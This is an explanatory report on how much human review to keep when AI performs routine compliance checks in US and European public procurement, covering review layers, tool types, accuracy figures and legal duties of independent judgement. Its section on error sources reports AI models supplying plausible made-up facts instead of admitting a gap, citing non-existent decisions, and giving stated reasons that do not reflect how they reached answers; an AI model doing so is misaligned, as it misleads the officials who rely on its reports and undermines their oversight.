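# How much human review to keep when AI does routine compliance checks in public procurement

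## Compliance checks in public procurement and who reviews them

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building work by governments. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* puts it at about 13% of gross domestic product in OECD countries. Almost every purchase has to meet rules that a private buyer would not face, covering who may bid, what the contract must contain, who has to approve the spending and how the buyer may choose a winner. A compliance check tests whether a purchase, a bid or a supplier meets one of those rules. Officials have traditionally made these checks themselves, and for larger purchases several offices may look at the same file in turn. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of them.

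Officials can review an AI system's compliance checks to different degrees. Suppose the system searches the government's list of excluded suppliers and reports that a bidder is not on it. An official could repeat the search before signing, glance at the result and sign, or look only when the contract is large or something about the bidder seems odd. The official could also never open the file, while a colleague tests the system every month on cases with known answers. These options take different amounts of time and let through different mistakes. The same choice arises for harder checks, such as whether a price is too low to be real, where two competent officials might disagree.

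### A cleaning contract from request to payment

Suppose a US federal agency needs a company to clean one of its office buildings, expects to spend $2 million, and receives six bids. The common rulebook for such purchases is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. The law firm Wiley Rein reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies already use the new text. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency that buys a commercial service for up to $9 million issues a request for quotations and then a purchase order. The six bids are therefore legally quotations, and the detailed evaluation rules for larger competitions do not bind the agency.

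The work starts when a contract specialist, the staff member who assembles the file, drafts the request and puts in the right clauses. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* has a table of about eighty clauses and variants, each of which goes in only if its own condition applies. A cleaning contract, for example, needs the clause on wage standards for service workers but not the one on armed security guards abroad. Under Part 1, the contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign a contract for the government and answer for it, must ensure before signing that the contract meets every legal requirement, "including clearances and approvals", and that funds are available.

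After the bids come in, the next checks concern the bidders. According to PubKGroup's *FAR Council Issues Final Rule on SAM Registration*, each company must be registered in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's supplier database, when it submits its proposal and again at award, but no longer continuously in between. SAM also holds the exclusion records of suppliers that agencies have suspended or debarred. Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul* calls for two searches of those records, one after the bids arrive and one immediately before award. The second search can find exclusions that were missing from the database during the first, because an agency has three business days to enter a new one.

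Another check is whether each bid is complete. Suppose the second bidder left out a certification about its legal record and the fourth forgot to price the weekend shifts. Part 9 gives the second bidder a chance to supply the certification. The missing price is harder to resolve. In larger negotiated competitions, the government job aid *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15* allows the contracting officer to clear up minor or clerical errors but not to let a bidder correct a material omission. The officer in these competitions may also seek clarification from one bidder without seeking it from the others. For a purchase as small as the cleaning contract, the officer has more freedom and can ask for revised quotations.

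Evaluation starts with the mandatory requirements, such as proof of insurance or a crew able to work nights, and then moves to price. Five of the bids are between $1.9 million and $2.3 million, and the sixth is $1.2 million. The contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable, where possible by comparing it with competing quotations, but that comparison mainly guards against paying too much. It doesn't establish whether anyone can clean the building for $1.2 million while paying lawful wages. US buyers address that question largely through what the FAR calls responsibility, meaning whether the supplier has the money, staff, record and integrity to do the job. Under Part 9, a supplier that has recently performed badly is presumed not responsible unless the cause was outside its control or it has fixed the problem. For a contract of this size, the officer must also read the government's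 database of past performance and integrity, which can hold five years of entries, some about quite different work.

The last check before award is for conflicts of interest. The fifth bidder employs a consultant who helped the agency write the cleaning schedule. The officer has to decide whether that gave the company an unfair advantage and, if so, whether anything short of rejecting the bid would remove it.

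Under Part 9, the officer's signature counts as a finding that the supplier is responsible. It covers many earlier checks, some of which the officer may have delegated. Finance staff then compare each monthly invoice with the order and the record of work received. The contracting officer may also appoint a representative to watch the work. The representative can report that the third floor was dirty but has no authority to change the price.

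### Routine checks and judgement checks

A routine check is a compliance check whose answer someone can look up or match, while a judgement check requires weighing facts. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* similarly distinguishes rule-based tasks, such as counting pages or spotting a missing certification, from assessments of risk, feasibility and technical tradeoffs. It argues that rule-based tools are easier to explain, validate and defend because anyone can follow their logic. The checks on the cleaning contract fall into the two categories as follows.

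| Check | Routine part | Judgement part |
|---|---|---|
| Required clauses | Is the clause there, given the value and type of purchase? | Does a reworded clause still fit normal commercial practice? |
| Approvals and funds | Are the signatures and the funding record in the file? | Little or none |
| Registration | Was the company registered at bid and at award? | Little or none |
| Exclusion list | Does the name or number match an active record? | Is a near match the same company under another name? |
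| Completeness | Is every form attached? | Is the gap a slip or a material omission? |
| Mandatory requirements | Does the insurance reach the stated amount? | Would the staffing plan work? |
| Price | Do the sums add up, and how far is the bid from the others? | Can the company do the work at that price? |
| Conflicts of interest | Did the bidder file its disclosure? | Does the consultant's role matter? |
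| Invoices | Do rates and hours match the order? | Was the work good enough to pay for in full? |

Most of the rows have something in both columns, so an agency cannot simply split its list of checks in two and hand the routine ones to a machine. The exclusion search is the best example. Matching an identification number is a lookup, but Part 9 also extends affiliation to a business organised after a debarment with the same or similar owners, managers or principal employees. The new company has a new name and number, so a search for either finds nothing. Only someone who compares the people and premises behind the two companies would notice the connection.

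### False clears and false flags

The AI gives a false clear when it passes something that breaks a rule, for example by reporting the re-formed cleaning company above as eligible. It raises a false flag when it reports a breach that does not exist, for example by confusing an honest bidder with a debarred one of nearly the same name.

A false clear mostly harms the public, which pays a supplier the government had decided not to deal with, or pays twice for the same month of cleaning. It also harms the honest bidders who lost to that supplier. A false flag first harms the wrongly flagged bidder, which may lose the contract and the money it spent preparing its bid. If that bid was the best one, the public may also pay more.

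The two mistakes also differ in how they come to light. Nobody inside the agency has an obvious reason to reopen a file the system has cleared, but a rejected bidder has reason to complain if it learns why it was rejected. Under the simplified procedures, a bidder gets a brief explanation if it asks for one, so a small cleaning company that does not ask may never find out about the mistaken match.

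US rules already contain some protection against wrongful rejection. When a contracting officer finds a small business not responsible, the officer must refer the matter to the Small Business Administration, and if that agency certifies the company as competent, the officer awards it the contract. This protection works one case at a time. The OECD notes that an official decides on bids one by one while an AI system can process many in seconds or minutes, so a bias in the system causes harm faster and more widely. A system that misreads a clause could repeat the error in every file in the agency, not just one official's, before anyone checks.

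### The layers of review

A review layer is a stage at which a person or office must examine a purchase before it can go ahead. The contract specialist comes first and knows the documents best, having put them together. The contracting officer adds authority and a second review, and is responsible for getting advice from lawyers, auditors and engineers where the purchase needs it. Auditors and courts come later, but they examine the same file, and the earlier reviewers work with them in mind.

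In a larger competition, a team of evaluators assesses the proposals and an official called the source selection authority makes the final choice. Under *Subpart 15.3* (2026) of the older FAR text, this official is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. The official has a legal duty to make a fresh decision using independent judgement. The Department of Energy's *Source Selection Guide* (2025), for example, calls for an "independent review and analysis" of the evaluators' work.

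Legal and policy reviewers bring specialist knowledge and have less stake in a deal that the buying office may badly want to close, but they do not review every file. At the Defense Information Systems Agency, *5801.9000 Scope and Definitions* requires them to review a file before it goes to the deciding official only if the purchase reaches $6.5 million or $10 million, depending on the office and the type of purchase. The cleaning contract would fall well below either threshold, although the contracting officer could still ask for a review. The Air Force's *5301.602-2 Responsibilities* requires contracting officers to obtain legal advice on a contract of any value when the meaning of a rule is in doubt, when they use unusual contract provisions or when a conflict of interest arises. Under that rule, the contracting officer would have to consult a lawyer about the fifth bidder's consultant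 even if the contract were small.

Some agencies add a review board, whose members can compare the purchase with others they have seen. At the Agriculture Department, the Acquisition and Property Division's *Standard Operating Procedures* (in a copy archived in 2009) required such a board to review every purchase above $1 million at the request stage and again at award. The board's work was to "supplement and not replace" the contracting officer's. Under those procedures, the cleaning contract would have gone through two board reviews, while the Defense Information Systems Agency's thresholds would not have required a lawyer to review it at all. The number of layers is partly each agency's own choice, which is one reason people argue about removing some.

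Auditors review contracts after the award, often after the money has been spent. They can compare hundreds of files and find patterns that no single file reveals, such as one consultant behind several winning bids. The last layer of review is the bid protest, a bidder's formal challenge to a contract decision, and it is the only layer that a losing bidder starts. In the United States, the bidder can protest to the agency itself, the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of Congress), or the Court of Federal Claims. In a protest, an outsider tests the agency's reasons against its records. George Mason University warns that an agency that can't reconstruct how it evaluated the bids may struggle in a protest even if the evaluation was reasonable. A written record is therefore part of what the earlier layers produce, and an AI tool that leaves none can cause problems even when its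 answers are right.

Separation of duties means dividing the work on a purchase among several people, so that someone else has a chance to catch one person's mistake or fraud. For example, under instructions archived in 2013 from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, a contracting officer who had prepared a file as contract specialist could not also do its final review.

### The European equivalents

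European Union law provides for similar checks under other names, chiefly in Directive 2014/24/EU, the main law on public contracts. Its exclusion grounds, which include corruption, fraud, unpaid taxes and grave professional misconduct, correspond to US suspension and debarment. There is no single EU-wide list of barred suppliers that a national buyer, or its AI system, could search. Each buyer applies the grounds itself, and a company with a bad record can usually argue that it has reformed. A check that a US official can often complete with a database search may therefore require judgement in Europe.

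The self-declaration form, officially the European Single Procurement Document, serves the same purpose as the US certifications. Bidders state that no exclusion ground applies to them and that they meet the conditions for taking part. To reduce paperwork, usually only the intended winner then has to produce the certificates. Checking the form therefore doesn't verify that what a company has declared about itself is true.

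The European term for the $1.2 million bid is "abnormally low tender". A buyer who thinks a price is abnormally low must ask the bidder to explain it, and may reject the bid only if the explanation does not account for the price. If the price is low because the company breaks labour law, the buyer must reject the bid. Software can identify the lowest of six prices, but a person has to read the bidder's explanation.

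### Three positions

One position is that a person should use their own judgement in every decision that binds a bidder, however routine the checks behind it. A second is that people should review only high-risk files, such as large, unusual or doubtful purchases, and let the rest proceed on the AI's result. A third is that agencies should cut the number of review layers and have people oversee the checking system as a whole, by testing it, sampling its results and correcting it when it goes wrong.

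## What AI systems check today and how they make mistakes

Which of these positions makes sense depends partly on the tools. Agencies use roughly three kinds for compliance checks: scripted bots that copy answers out of databases, language models that compare a document with a rule, and agents that carry out several such steps in a row. These tools give the reviewer different things to look at and fail in different ways.

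### Scripted bots

A scripted bot follows fixed instructions. To check the cleaning bidders against the exclusion list, a contract specialist would give the bot each company's identification number. The bot would open SAM, enter the number, copy the result into a form, save a dated screenshot and go on to the next database. By about 2020 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had a bot like this to collect the records a contracting officer needs to decide whether a supplier is responsible, though the officer still made the decision.

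The reviewer sees a completed form with the records behind it and can repeat any search in a minute or two. The script doesn't weigh evidence, so the bot would miss the re-formed cleaning company, as any search by number would. Bots also fail when someone mistypes a number or when a database changes its layout. The worst case is probably a search that fails without an error message, because the form may then show the same blank as it would for a clean supplier.

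People are not very reliable at this work either. At the Department of the Interior, staff pick a code for each purchase from a list of about 10,000, 662 of which require a special approval for information technology. According to GovWin IQ's *What Interior's Newest AI Tools Mean for Federal Contractors* (2026), the department's inspector general found nearly 9,000 purchases between October 2021 and July 2024 under three catch-all codes for "other" services. Auditors read the descriptions of 167 of them and found that most were technology purchases without the proper approval, including obvious ones such as software and Wi-Fi. Interior has since added three bots, named Bob, Bobby and Oz, partly to prevent such misclassification and partly to fill gaps left by staff cuts. GovWin IQ expects fewer errors and faster awards, but this is an analyst's forecast that isn't backed by an error rate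 for the bots.

The evidence for another bot, CODY, is also thin. PubKGroup's *GSA Has a New Bot to Automate Pre-Award Research* cites a social media post by Stephen Ehikian, then acting head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other federal agencies. Ehikian wrote that CODY would save contracting officers hours of manual research and had already led to the cancellation of one contract.

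### Language models that compare a document with a rule

A script can't tell whether a staffing plan covers night work, because bidders may describe it in different ways. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, handles varied wording much better. Developers often combine the model with a search step, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) built such a system to check companies' internal documents against security and other standards, and *CTRAG* describes it in detail. The steps would be much the same for a bid.

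The developers turn each rule into a question, for example whether a company's procedures assign roles and responsibilities for responding to security incidents. Software then splits the company's documents into passages and finds those closest in meaning to the question. The model receives the question, these passages and a few worked examples, and outputs "pass" or "fail". Under the guidelines for the incident question, the analyst must also confirm that the company reviewed the policy within the past 12 months, so a correct answer may need passages from two documents.

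At the end, the reviewer sees a verdict, usually with a written reason and the passages behind it. The reviewer can quickly confirm that a passage exists and supports the verdict, but it is much harder to notice a passage that the search missed, since it isn't on the screen. The written reason also needs some caution, because research cited in *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's stated reasoning does not reliably reflect how it reached its answer. In the paper's design, a person reviews the reason given for each rule and makes the final determination.

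### Agents that chain the checks

An agent is a model that can operate other software and choose its own next step. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes "co-pilots" inside the agency's business systems that compile the relevant regulations, validate inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers. On the cleaning contract, an agent might work out which clauses apply, run the exclusion searches, compare the staffing plans with the request and draft the memo that the officer signs.

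The officer mainly sees the memo and has to look up the earlier steps in a log, if they were recorded. Small error rates also add up over several steps. If an agent got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every step right in about 77% of five-step files and about 60% of ten-step files. Real errors are not independent, and a capable agent sometimes notices that a later result contradicts an earlier one. But a wrong clause list at the start can also lead to a memo that looks complete.

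One way to limit this is to keep the model out of any step a script can do. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) took that approach when it asked vendors for ideas on contract closeout, the paperwork that ends a finished contract. Scripts would handle the steps with fixed answers, and AI would do interpretive work such as sorting documents and spotting anomalies. This was a request for information ahead of a pilot, so it shows the department's thinking but doesn't test how well the split works.

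### Systems in use and the figures behind them

GSA's Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence tool (CALI) was an attempt to have AI check whole bids. According to GSA's *AI Inventory*, the contracting officer would send CALI the solicitation and all the proposals. CALI would then check the format, the forms, the bidders' representations and certifications, and whether each proposal met the stated requirements. Most of these checks are routine, although the last can require judgement. Evaluators would review the results in CALI and send final versions back to the software that managed the competition. GSA was training the tool on sample licence agreements from one of its large purchasing programmes.

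GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025), a copy of the agency's December 2024 list, marks CALI as "Retired", and GSA left it out of the list it updated in April 2026. None of the three lists includes an accuracy figure for CALI or a reason for dropping it. CALI is therefore evidence of what an agency tried, not of what agencies do now.

GSA's April 2026 inventory has thirteen entries under procurement and financial management. Five are in use, one is a pilot and seven are in development. Of the five in use, only the Solicitation Review Tool checks purchases against a rule. It flags technology solicitations on the government's SAM.gov website that lack required compliance language. According to the 2024 inventory, agencies validated the results for their own solicitations, and GSA reviewed a random sample by hand every month. A random sample can give a good estimate of the tool's error rate if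 it includes solicitations the tool passed as well as those it flagged. GSA does not give the results of these reviews in its inventories.

SINSpector, a tool in development, would look for prohibited or out-of-scope products in GSA's online catalogue. GSA cites staff reductions as one reason for building it. The target for another tool, also in development, is to cut data entry by 80%. Data entry now takes between 45 minutes and an hour per contract.

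Totals for whole departments are even less useful for judging how much procurement checking AI has taken over, because they cover every kind of work the departments do. MeriTalk reported that Veterans Affairs listed 367 uses of AI for 2025, of which 138 were in operation, 21 were pilots, 136 were in development and 72 had ended. The Department of Energy listed 340, according to Government Executive (2026). The Pentagon does not have to report its uses, but bidders sometimes learn about them from the solicitation. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, discusses a notice in which US Special Operations Command warned that it might use AI to summarise proposals, identify compliance with the requirements and highlight strengths, weaknesses or risks. Officials would make all the final judgements.

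Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General developed Alice, which searches bids, contracts and public notices for about 40 types of risk. The OECD reports that Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, roughly one for every 940 purchases. Those audits involved contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Between 2019 and 2022, its alerts led officials to suspend or cancel bids worth about €1.5 billion, and the average audit time fell from 400 days to eight.

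These figures show that Alice is heavily used and that officials act on its alerts, but not how often it is right. Measuring that would require the number of mistaken alerts and, harder to get, the number of irregular purchases among the roughly 190,000 that led to no audit. A suspended bid does not prove a breach either, since an agency may suspend a purchase, find nothing wrong and carry on. Chile's central purchasing body, ChileCompra, has an observatory that uses language models to look for irregularities in procurement data. The OECD credits it with making oversight more efficient but gives no figures.

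### Measured accuracy

Researchers have tested compliance checking against known answers, though mostly outside procurement. Roman and colleagues used 45 documents from one company and 240 questions that expert analysts had already answered pass or fail. In the version that they deployed as a trial inside one of the Big Four accounting firms, the system had a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 78%. Recall is the share of the real cases that a system finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 combines the two:

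F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of 78% and a recall of 85% imply a precision of about 72%. The paper treats high recall as a sign of few missed breaches, so for every 100 real breaches the system would find 85, give 15 false clears and raise about 33 false flags. Its output might be quite useful to an analyst who was going to read the file anyway, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting a bidder or leaving the file unread. The test also treats the analysts' judgments as always correct, so some of the system's apparent errors could be the analysts' mistakes.

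Xu and colleagues worked on a harder problem, checking the statements on modern slavery in supply chains that Australian law requires large companies to publish. Using a collection of 5,731 statements, they tested how well models could classify sentences as meeting or not meeting each of nine legal criteria. Two criteria were simple, such as whether someone had signed the statement. The other seven required more interpretation, such as whether the company had described concrete steps to reduce its risks. The researchers trained a small model, using a second model to score its reasoning against the legal rules. The small model reached an average F1 of 0.639, higher than much larger general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

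Those general models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far stronger, so 0.639 is probably well below what an agency could get today. The lesson about training on specific rules may hold up better than the score. The OECD found little dedicated research on AI in procurement, and the studies it cites mostly predict wrongdoing rather than test compliance with a rule. In one study of 119,000 Hungarian tenders, researchers raised accuracy from 77% to 82% by adding the text of the tender documents to the other data.

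Accuracy can also mislead when breaches are rare. If 2% of files contain a breach, a system that passes every file is 98% accurate but catches nothing. An agency deciding whether to stop reading cleared files needs to know how many files the system wrongly cleared, ideally for each type of check.

### Where the mistakes come from

Many rules have exceptions, and a system can find the rule without finding the exception. Under one of the Australian criteria, a company that has found modern slavery in its business should describe what it did to remedy it, while a company that has found none may describe what it would do. A system that retrieves only the first half of that rule could wrongly fail a company that found none. The US presumption against a supplier with a bad recent record also has an exception. If the search returns the presumption and the bad rating but not the supplier's explanation,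 the system may wrongly flag the supplier.

Rules also change, as the one on continuous registration in SAM did. A system that still had the old text in its library would wrongly reject a cleaning company whose registration lapsed for a week between bid and award, even if the model's reasoning was perfect and its quotation accurate. The reviewer would catch the mistake only by knowing the rule had changed or checking the date of the text.

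Models sometimes invent references too. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office ruled on a protest over a Veterans Affairs janitorial contract worth up to $50 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026), the office could not locate four decisions the protester had cited, and the company apologised for errors that bore "the hallmarks" of AI. The company lost because it had not submitted a required certification, the sort of gap a routine check should find. The invented references came from the bidder, but a model drafting an agency's evaluation memo could also produce them. This error is fairly easy to catch because a simple script can look up every cited decision and flag any that do not exist.

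Guessing is harder to catch. If a cleaning proposal never mentions the amount of insurance cover, a model should report that the amount is missing, but it may supply a plausible one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures a related tendency with factual questions. Among the questions a model cannot answer correctly, the firm counts how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test covers recall of facts, not the handling of a supplied document, so the percentages won't carry over to a bid file. Still, models near the top of the general rankings differ widely on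 this test, and an agency would do well to test for guessing on its own files, including some with the key fact removed.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review of 2025

Some systems cut a long document short before the model receives it. This happened in 2025 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and benefits for US veterans. An executive order that February gave the department 30 days to review its contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built an AI tool to find contracts that the department could cancel. The tool judged whether a contract was needed, which is not a compliance check, because it had no rule to check the contract against. But it also had to extract facts from the contracts, and in doing so it made mistakes that a compliance tool could make too.

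ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025. The tool gave a general-purpose language model only the first 10,000 or so characters of each contract, which is a few pages, although contracts can be very long. It instructed the model to label a contract "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it, unless the contract directly supported patient care. It also instructed the model to assess whether the department's own employees could do the work, although the model had no information about those employees.

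The VA's AI contract-review tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the tool had listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands of dollars. The procurement and AI experts who looked at the system also objected to its vague criteria. According to Particle.news' *VA Charts New AI Course After Error-Prone Contract-Review System Kills Essentials*, these criteria led the tool to class essential services as ones the department could cancel.

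Department staff reviewed the tool's recommendations, and its developer, Sahil Lavingia, told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and just do what it said. The department ended roughly 600 contracts, including some for gene sequencing and for tools to improve nursing care. The difference of about 1,400 between contracts flagged and contracts ended is not a count of mistakes that staff caught. Some flags may have been reasonable, staff may have kept contracts for reasons unrelated to the tool, and the 600 may include contracts that the tool never flagged.

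Some of the department's own figures were also wrong. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department first valued the contracts it had ended at $120.9 billion, and that a watchdog later put the value at $1.1 billion. Nobody has shown that the AI tool caused that error.

### False and AI-written supplier documents

A tool can also process a document correctly and reach the wrong result because the document is false. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes over federal contracts, found that a contractor may have used AI to alter its financial records. The contractor, a construction management company called Venergy, was seeking about $4.23 million from Veterans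 Affairs after the department ended its contract. During the case, Venergy produced audited financial statements for several years. On three of them, white boxes covered schedules of the company's earnings and contracts.

The company's chief executive and its outside accountant testified that they had not altered anything. The chief executive said a former employee who was keen on Grok, an AI tool, had access to the PDF software, but he said he did not know whether this person had changed the documents. The company had not asked the former employee or investigated. The board penalized the company by dismissing its $4.23 million claim. It said the department would otherwise, without the discovery, have had to defend itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

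It is therefore only possible that AI was used in this case, and covering part of a page with a white box does not require it. The department found the changes when a construction damages expert it had hired could not reconcile the statements with information the department already had. A system that checked only whether Venergy had supplied audited statements for each year might well have passed them. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that finding AI fraud now depends on whistleblowers or on something so obviously bad that a person can spot it, and that this will get harder as the tools improve.

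Honest bidders also use AI. *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026) describes contractors that use it to check their own proposals for compliance and tailor the text to the solicitation, while agencies use it to evaluate the proposals they receive. The paper makes a policy argument and does not measure the effect, but a pass from the agency's checker is probably weaker evidence than it used to be that a company can do the work, because a bidder can revise its proposal until its own checker finds no gaps. For the cleaning contract, a model can confirm that an insurance certificate shows the right amount, but someone has to ask the insurer whether the policy exists.

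## The case for a human judgement behind every decision that binds a bidder

No US federal acquisition rule covers how agencies may use AI in evaluating bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). People who want a human judgement behind every binding decision therefore rely on older rules about how officials must decide. Jessica Tillipman argues in *Abdicated Judgment* that these rules assume a person who deliberates, understands the basis for the decision and can explain it in the record. On this view, when a company loses a public contract, the government owes it a reason that an official actually held at the time of the decision.

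A decision binds a bidder when it settles the bidder's position in the competition. Examples are awarding the contract, rejecting a bid as incomplete, and finding a company not responsible. Reporting that a registration is current does not bind the bidder, although the award may later depend on it.

### The duty to decide independently

For larger negotiated competitions, the main US rule is FAR *15.308 Source selection decision*, which requires the source selection authority (SSA) to compare the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation. The SSA may use reports and analyses by others, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The SSA must also document the reasons for any tradeoffs, including what the government gains by paying more, but does not have to quantify them.

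Suppose an agency wants one company to clean forty buildings and has two bidders left. One asks for $41 million and has an adequate plan. The other asks for $44 million and would put a supervisor in every building at night. The official may choose the more expensive bid, but must explain in the file why night supervision is worth the extra $3 million to this agency. Citing the second bidder's higher rating isn't enough, because the rating doesn't show why the difference is worth the money. The official doesn't have to show, though, that the supervisors would save $3 million.

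The Army's rule, *5115.308 Source selection decision*, calls for a single summary document that sets out the official's reasoning and which the Army can release to the Government Accountability Office. Courts have also enforced this duty. The Court of Federal Claims' *Coastal International Security, Inc. v. USA* (2010) describes an earlier order in a dispute between two security companies over a NASA contract. The court had told NASA to appoint a new source selection authority to explain in detail which proposal offered the best value, and wanted the decision to reflect that official's "independent and considered judgment".

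The FAR rewrite moved this duty but probably did not remove it. Vernon Edwards, in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, compares the old and new tables of contents and places the source selection decision in the new section 15.205. Jeffrey Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, instructed GSA's buyers to follow the new text from 3 November 2025. His list of changes, which he says is not exhaustive, includes no change to the source selection decision. The new Part 15 is not yet a permanent regulation. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the council formally proposed it on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for the final version.

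### The rational connection between facts and choice

The general duty to act rationally applies even to a small purchase like the $2 million cleaning contract, which section 15.308 does not govern. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how federal agencies make decisions, courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or capricious. The Court of Federal Claims applies the same standard to bid protests.

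The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. A federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court found the agency's explanation inadequate, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and a court will not supply a reason the agency never gave.

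For a contract award, the file therefore needs the relevant facts about each proposal, the choice, and reasoning that connects the facts to the choice under the criteria the agency announced. Section 15.308 sets a different test, under which it also matters whose reasoning it was. An official who thought hard about the forty buildings but wrote nothing down would fail both tests. A coherent report that nobody in the agency had weighed might look rational and still breach section 15.308.

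The Government Accountability Office takes a similar approach to orders that agencies place under contracts GSA has already negotiated. In a decision reproduced by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, the office accepted that a deciding official may disagree with the evaluators, provided the official's own judgement is reasonable, consistent with the solicitation and adequately documented.

### A longer record with less judgement in it

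Tillipman imagines a source selection authority who is short of staff and close to a deadline. An AI assistant has rated the proposals, drafted the evaluation and recommended a winner. The official reads its fifty-page report, notices no errors and adopts it as the agency's decision. When a losing bidder protests, the official can repeat the ratings but cannot show how the tool weighed quality against price.

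The official in this example spent time reading fifty pages for mistakes and may have found some, but that is different work from choosing between the bids. In the competition for the forty buildings, the report could describe both staffing plans accurately, add up the prices correctly and recommend the $44 million bid. The official would find nothing to correct, yet nobody in the government would have decided whether night supervisors were worth $3 million.

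AI makes this harder to notice because it is good at producing what procurement law requires. A model can quickly write detailed narratives, comparison tables and ratings, so the record gets longer with less human judgement in it. A lawyer or a colleague might spot before the award that a short file gives no reasons, but a long file may hide the same gap. When staff had to write the fifty pages themselves, the length was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the proposals, but it no longer is. Courts already refuse to treat repetition as judgement. Tillipman cites *Serco v. United States* (2008) for the principle that an agency must do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of competing proposals.

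Tillipman thinks present conditions make the problem worse. The US acquisition workforce is smaller and less experienced than it used to be, and few of its members know much about AI. Even a full description of a model's training data would not help most of them explain why one cleaning plan beat another. Commercial licences often keep agencies from seeing that description or the internal logs. The law professor Cary Coglianese calls this "nested opacity", because the contract hides a system that was already hard to understand. Tillipman wants agencies to negotiate for enough information to see how a tool applies the solicitation's criteria, and for the practical ability to override it. She doubts they will succeed, since the government has been signing cheap, agency-wide deals with leading AI firms on standard commercial terms.

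The remedy for any one purchase is fairly simple, though. If the official works through the tradeoff independently and writes down the reasoning, the agency can largely cure the defect in the record. The official in the example mainly lacked the time to do this.

### Conditions for the tool and the exception for narrow uses

Tillipman does not want courts to ban AI from source selection. She sets four conditions for a tool's output:

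1. It should give its reasons in a form people can read.
2. It should follow the evaluation criteria in the solicitation.
3. It should link its conclusions to the content of the proposals.
4. Evaluators should be able to question, revise, supplement or reject it, and their changes should reflect independent judgement rather than "cosmetic editing".

A bare score of seven out of ten for staffing would fail at least the first and third conditions. A useful output might state that the solicitation gives most weight to night coverage and that the bidder offers one supervisor for every three buildings after 8 p.m. (page 14). An evaluator can check page 14, decide that this is enough for small offices and change the assessment.

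The fourth condition is difficult to verify without a record of what the tool produced. George Mason University recommends that agencies keep the tool's outputs and note which ones the evaluators accepted or rejected. US Special Operations Command, whose notice reserved all final judgements for officials, described its tool as an "output-only system" whose report data it does not save. Burr & Forman ask how a losing bidder could test such a tool. They also mention a January 2026 protest in which Salient CRGT alleged that an agency had used AI instead of its evaluators. The company dropped the argument, apparently because it had no information to support it. If the duty depends on protests to enforce it, it may not help a bidder much when the evidence is gone.

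Tillipman concedes that narrow uses of AI, such as supporting market research or flagging outdated contract clauses, may pose manageable risks. Her concern begins where a tool moves into discretionary work, so this view doesn't require anyone to repeat every routine lookup. If a bot finds a bidder's identification number in an active exclusion record, the complete reason for rejecting the bid is the rule, the record and the match. The contracting officer can confirm all of this from the saved record and explain it in one sentence.

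The view requires one person's judgement for each binding decision, which is far less than one for each check. The cleaning contract has about eighty clauses and variants to test before anyone looks at the bidders, but the agency has only six bidders to decide on. Some of those decisions depend on a judgement check. On this view, an official has to decide whether the fourth bidder's missing weekend prices are a slip or a material omission before the agency rejects the bid.

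### Italy's article 30

Italy has written a similar requirement into its procurement law. Under Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code (Legislative Decree 36/2023), public buyers must automate their work where possible, including with AI. But where they automate a decision, the process must include a human contribution able to check, validate or refute it. The wording closely follows a 2019 judgment of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, in a case about an algorithm that assigned teachers to posts.

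The article also gives bidders a right to know that an automated process is being used on them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Buyers must secure access to the source code and documentation when they acquire a system. Tillipman wants US agencies to bargain for much of this, but Italian buyers can rely on a statute when they negotiate.

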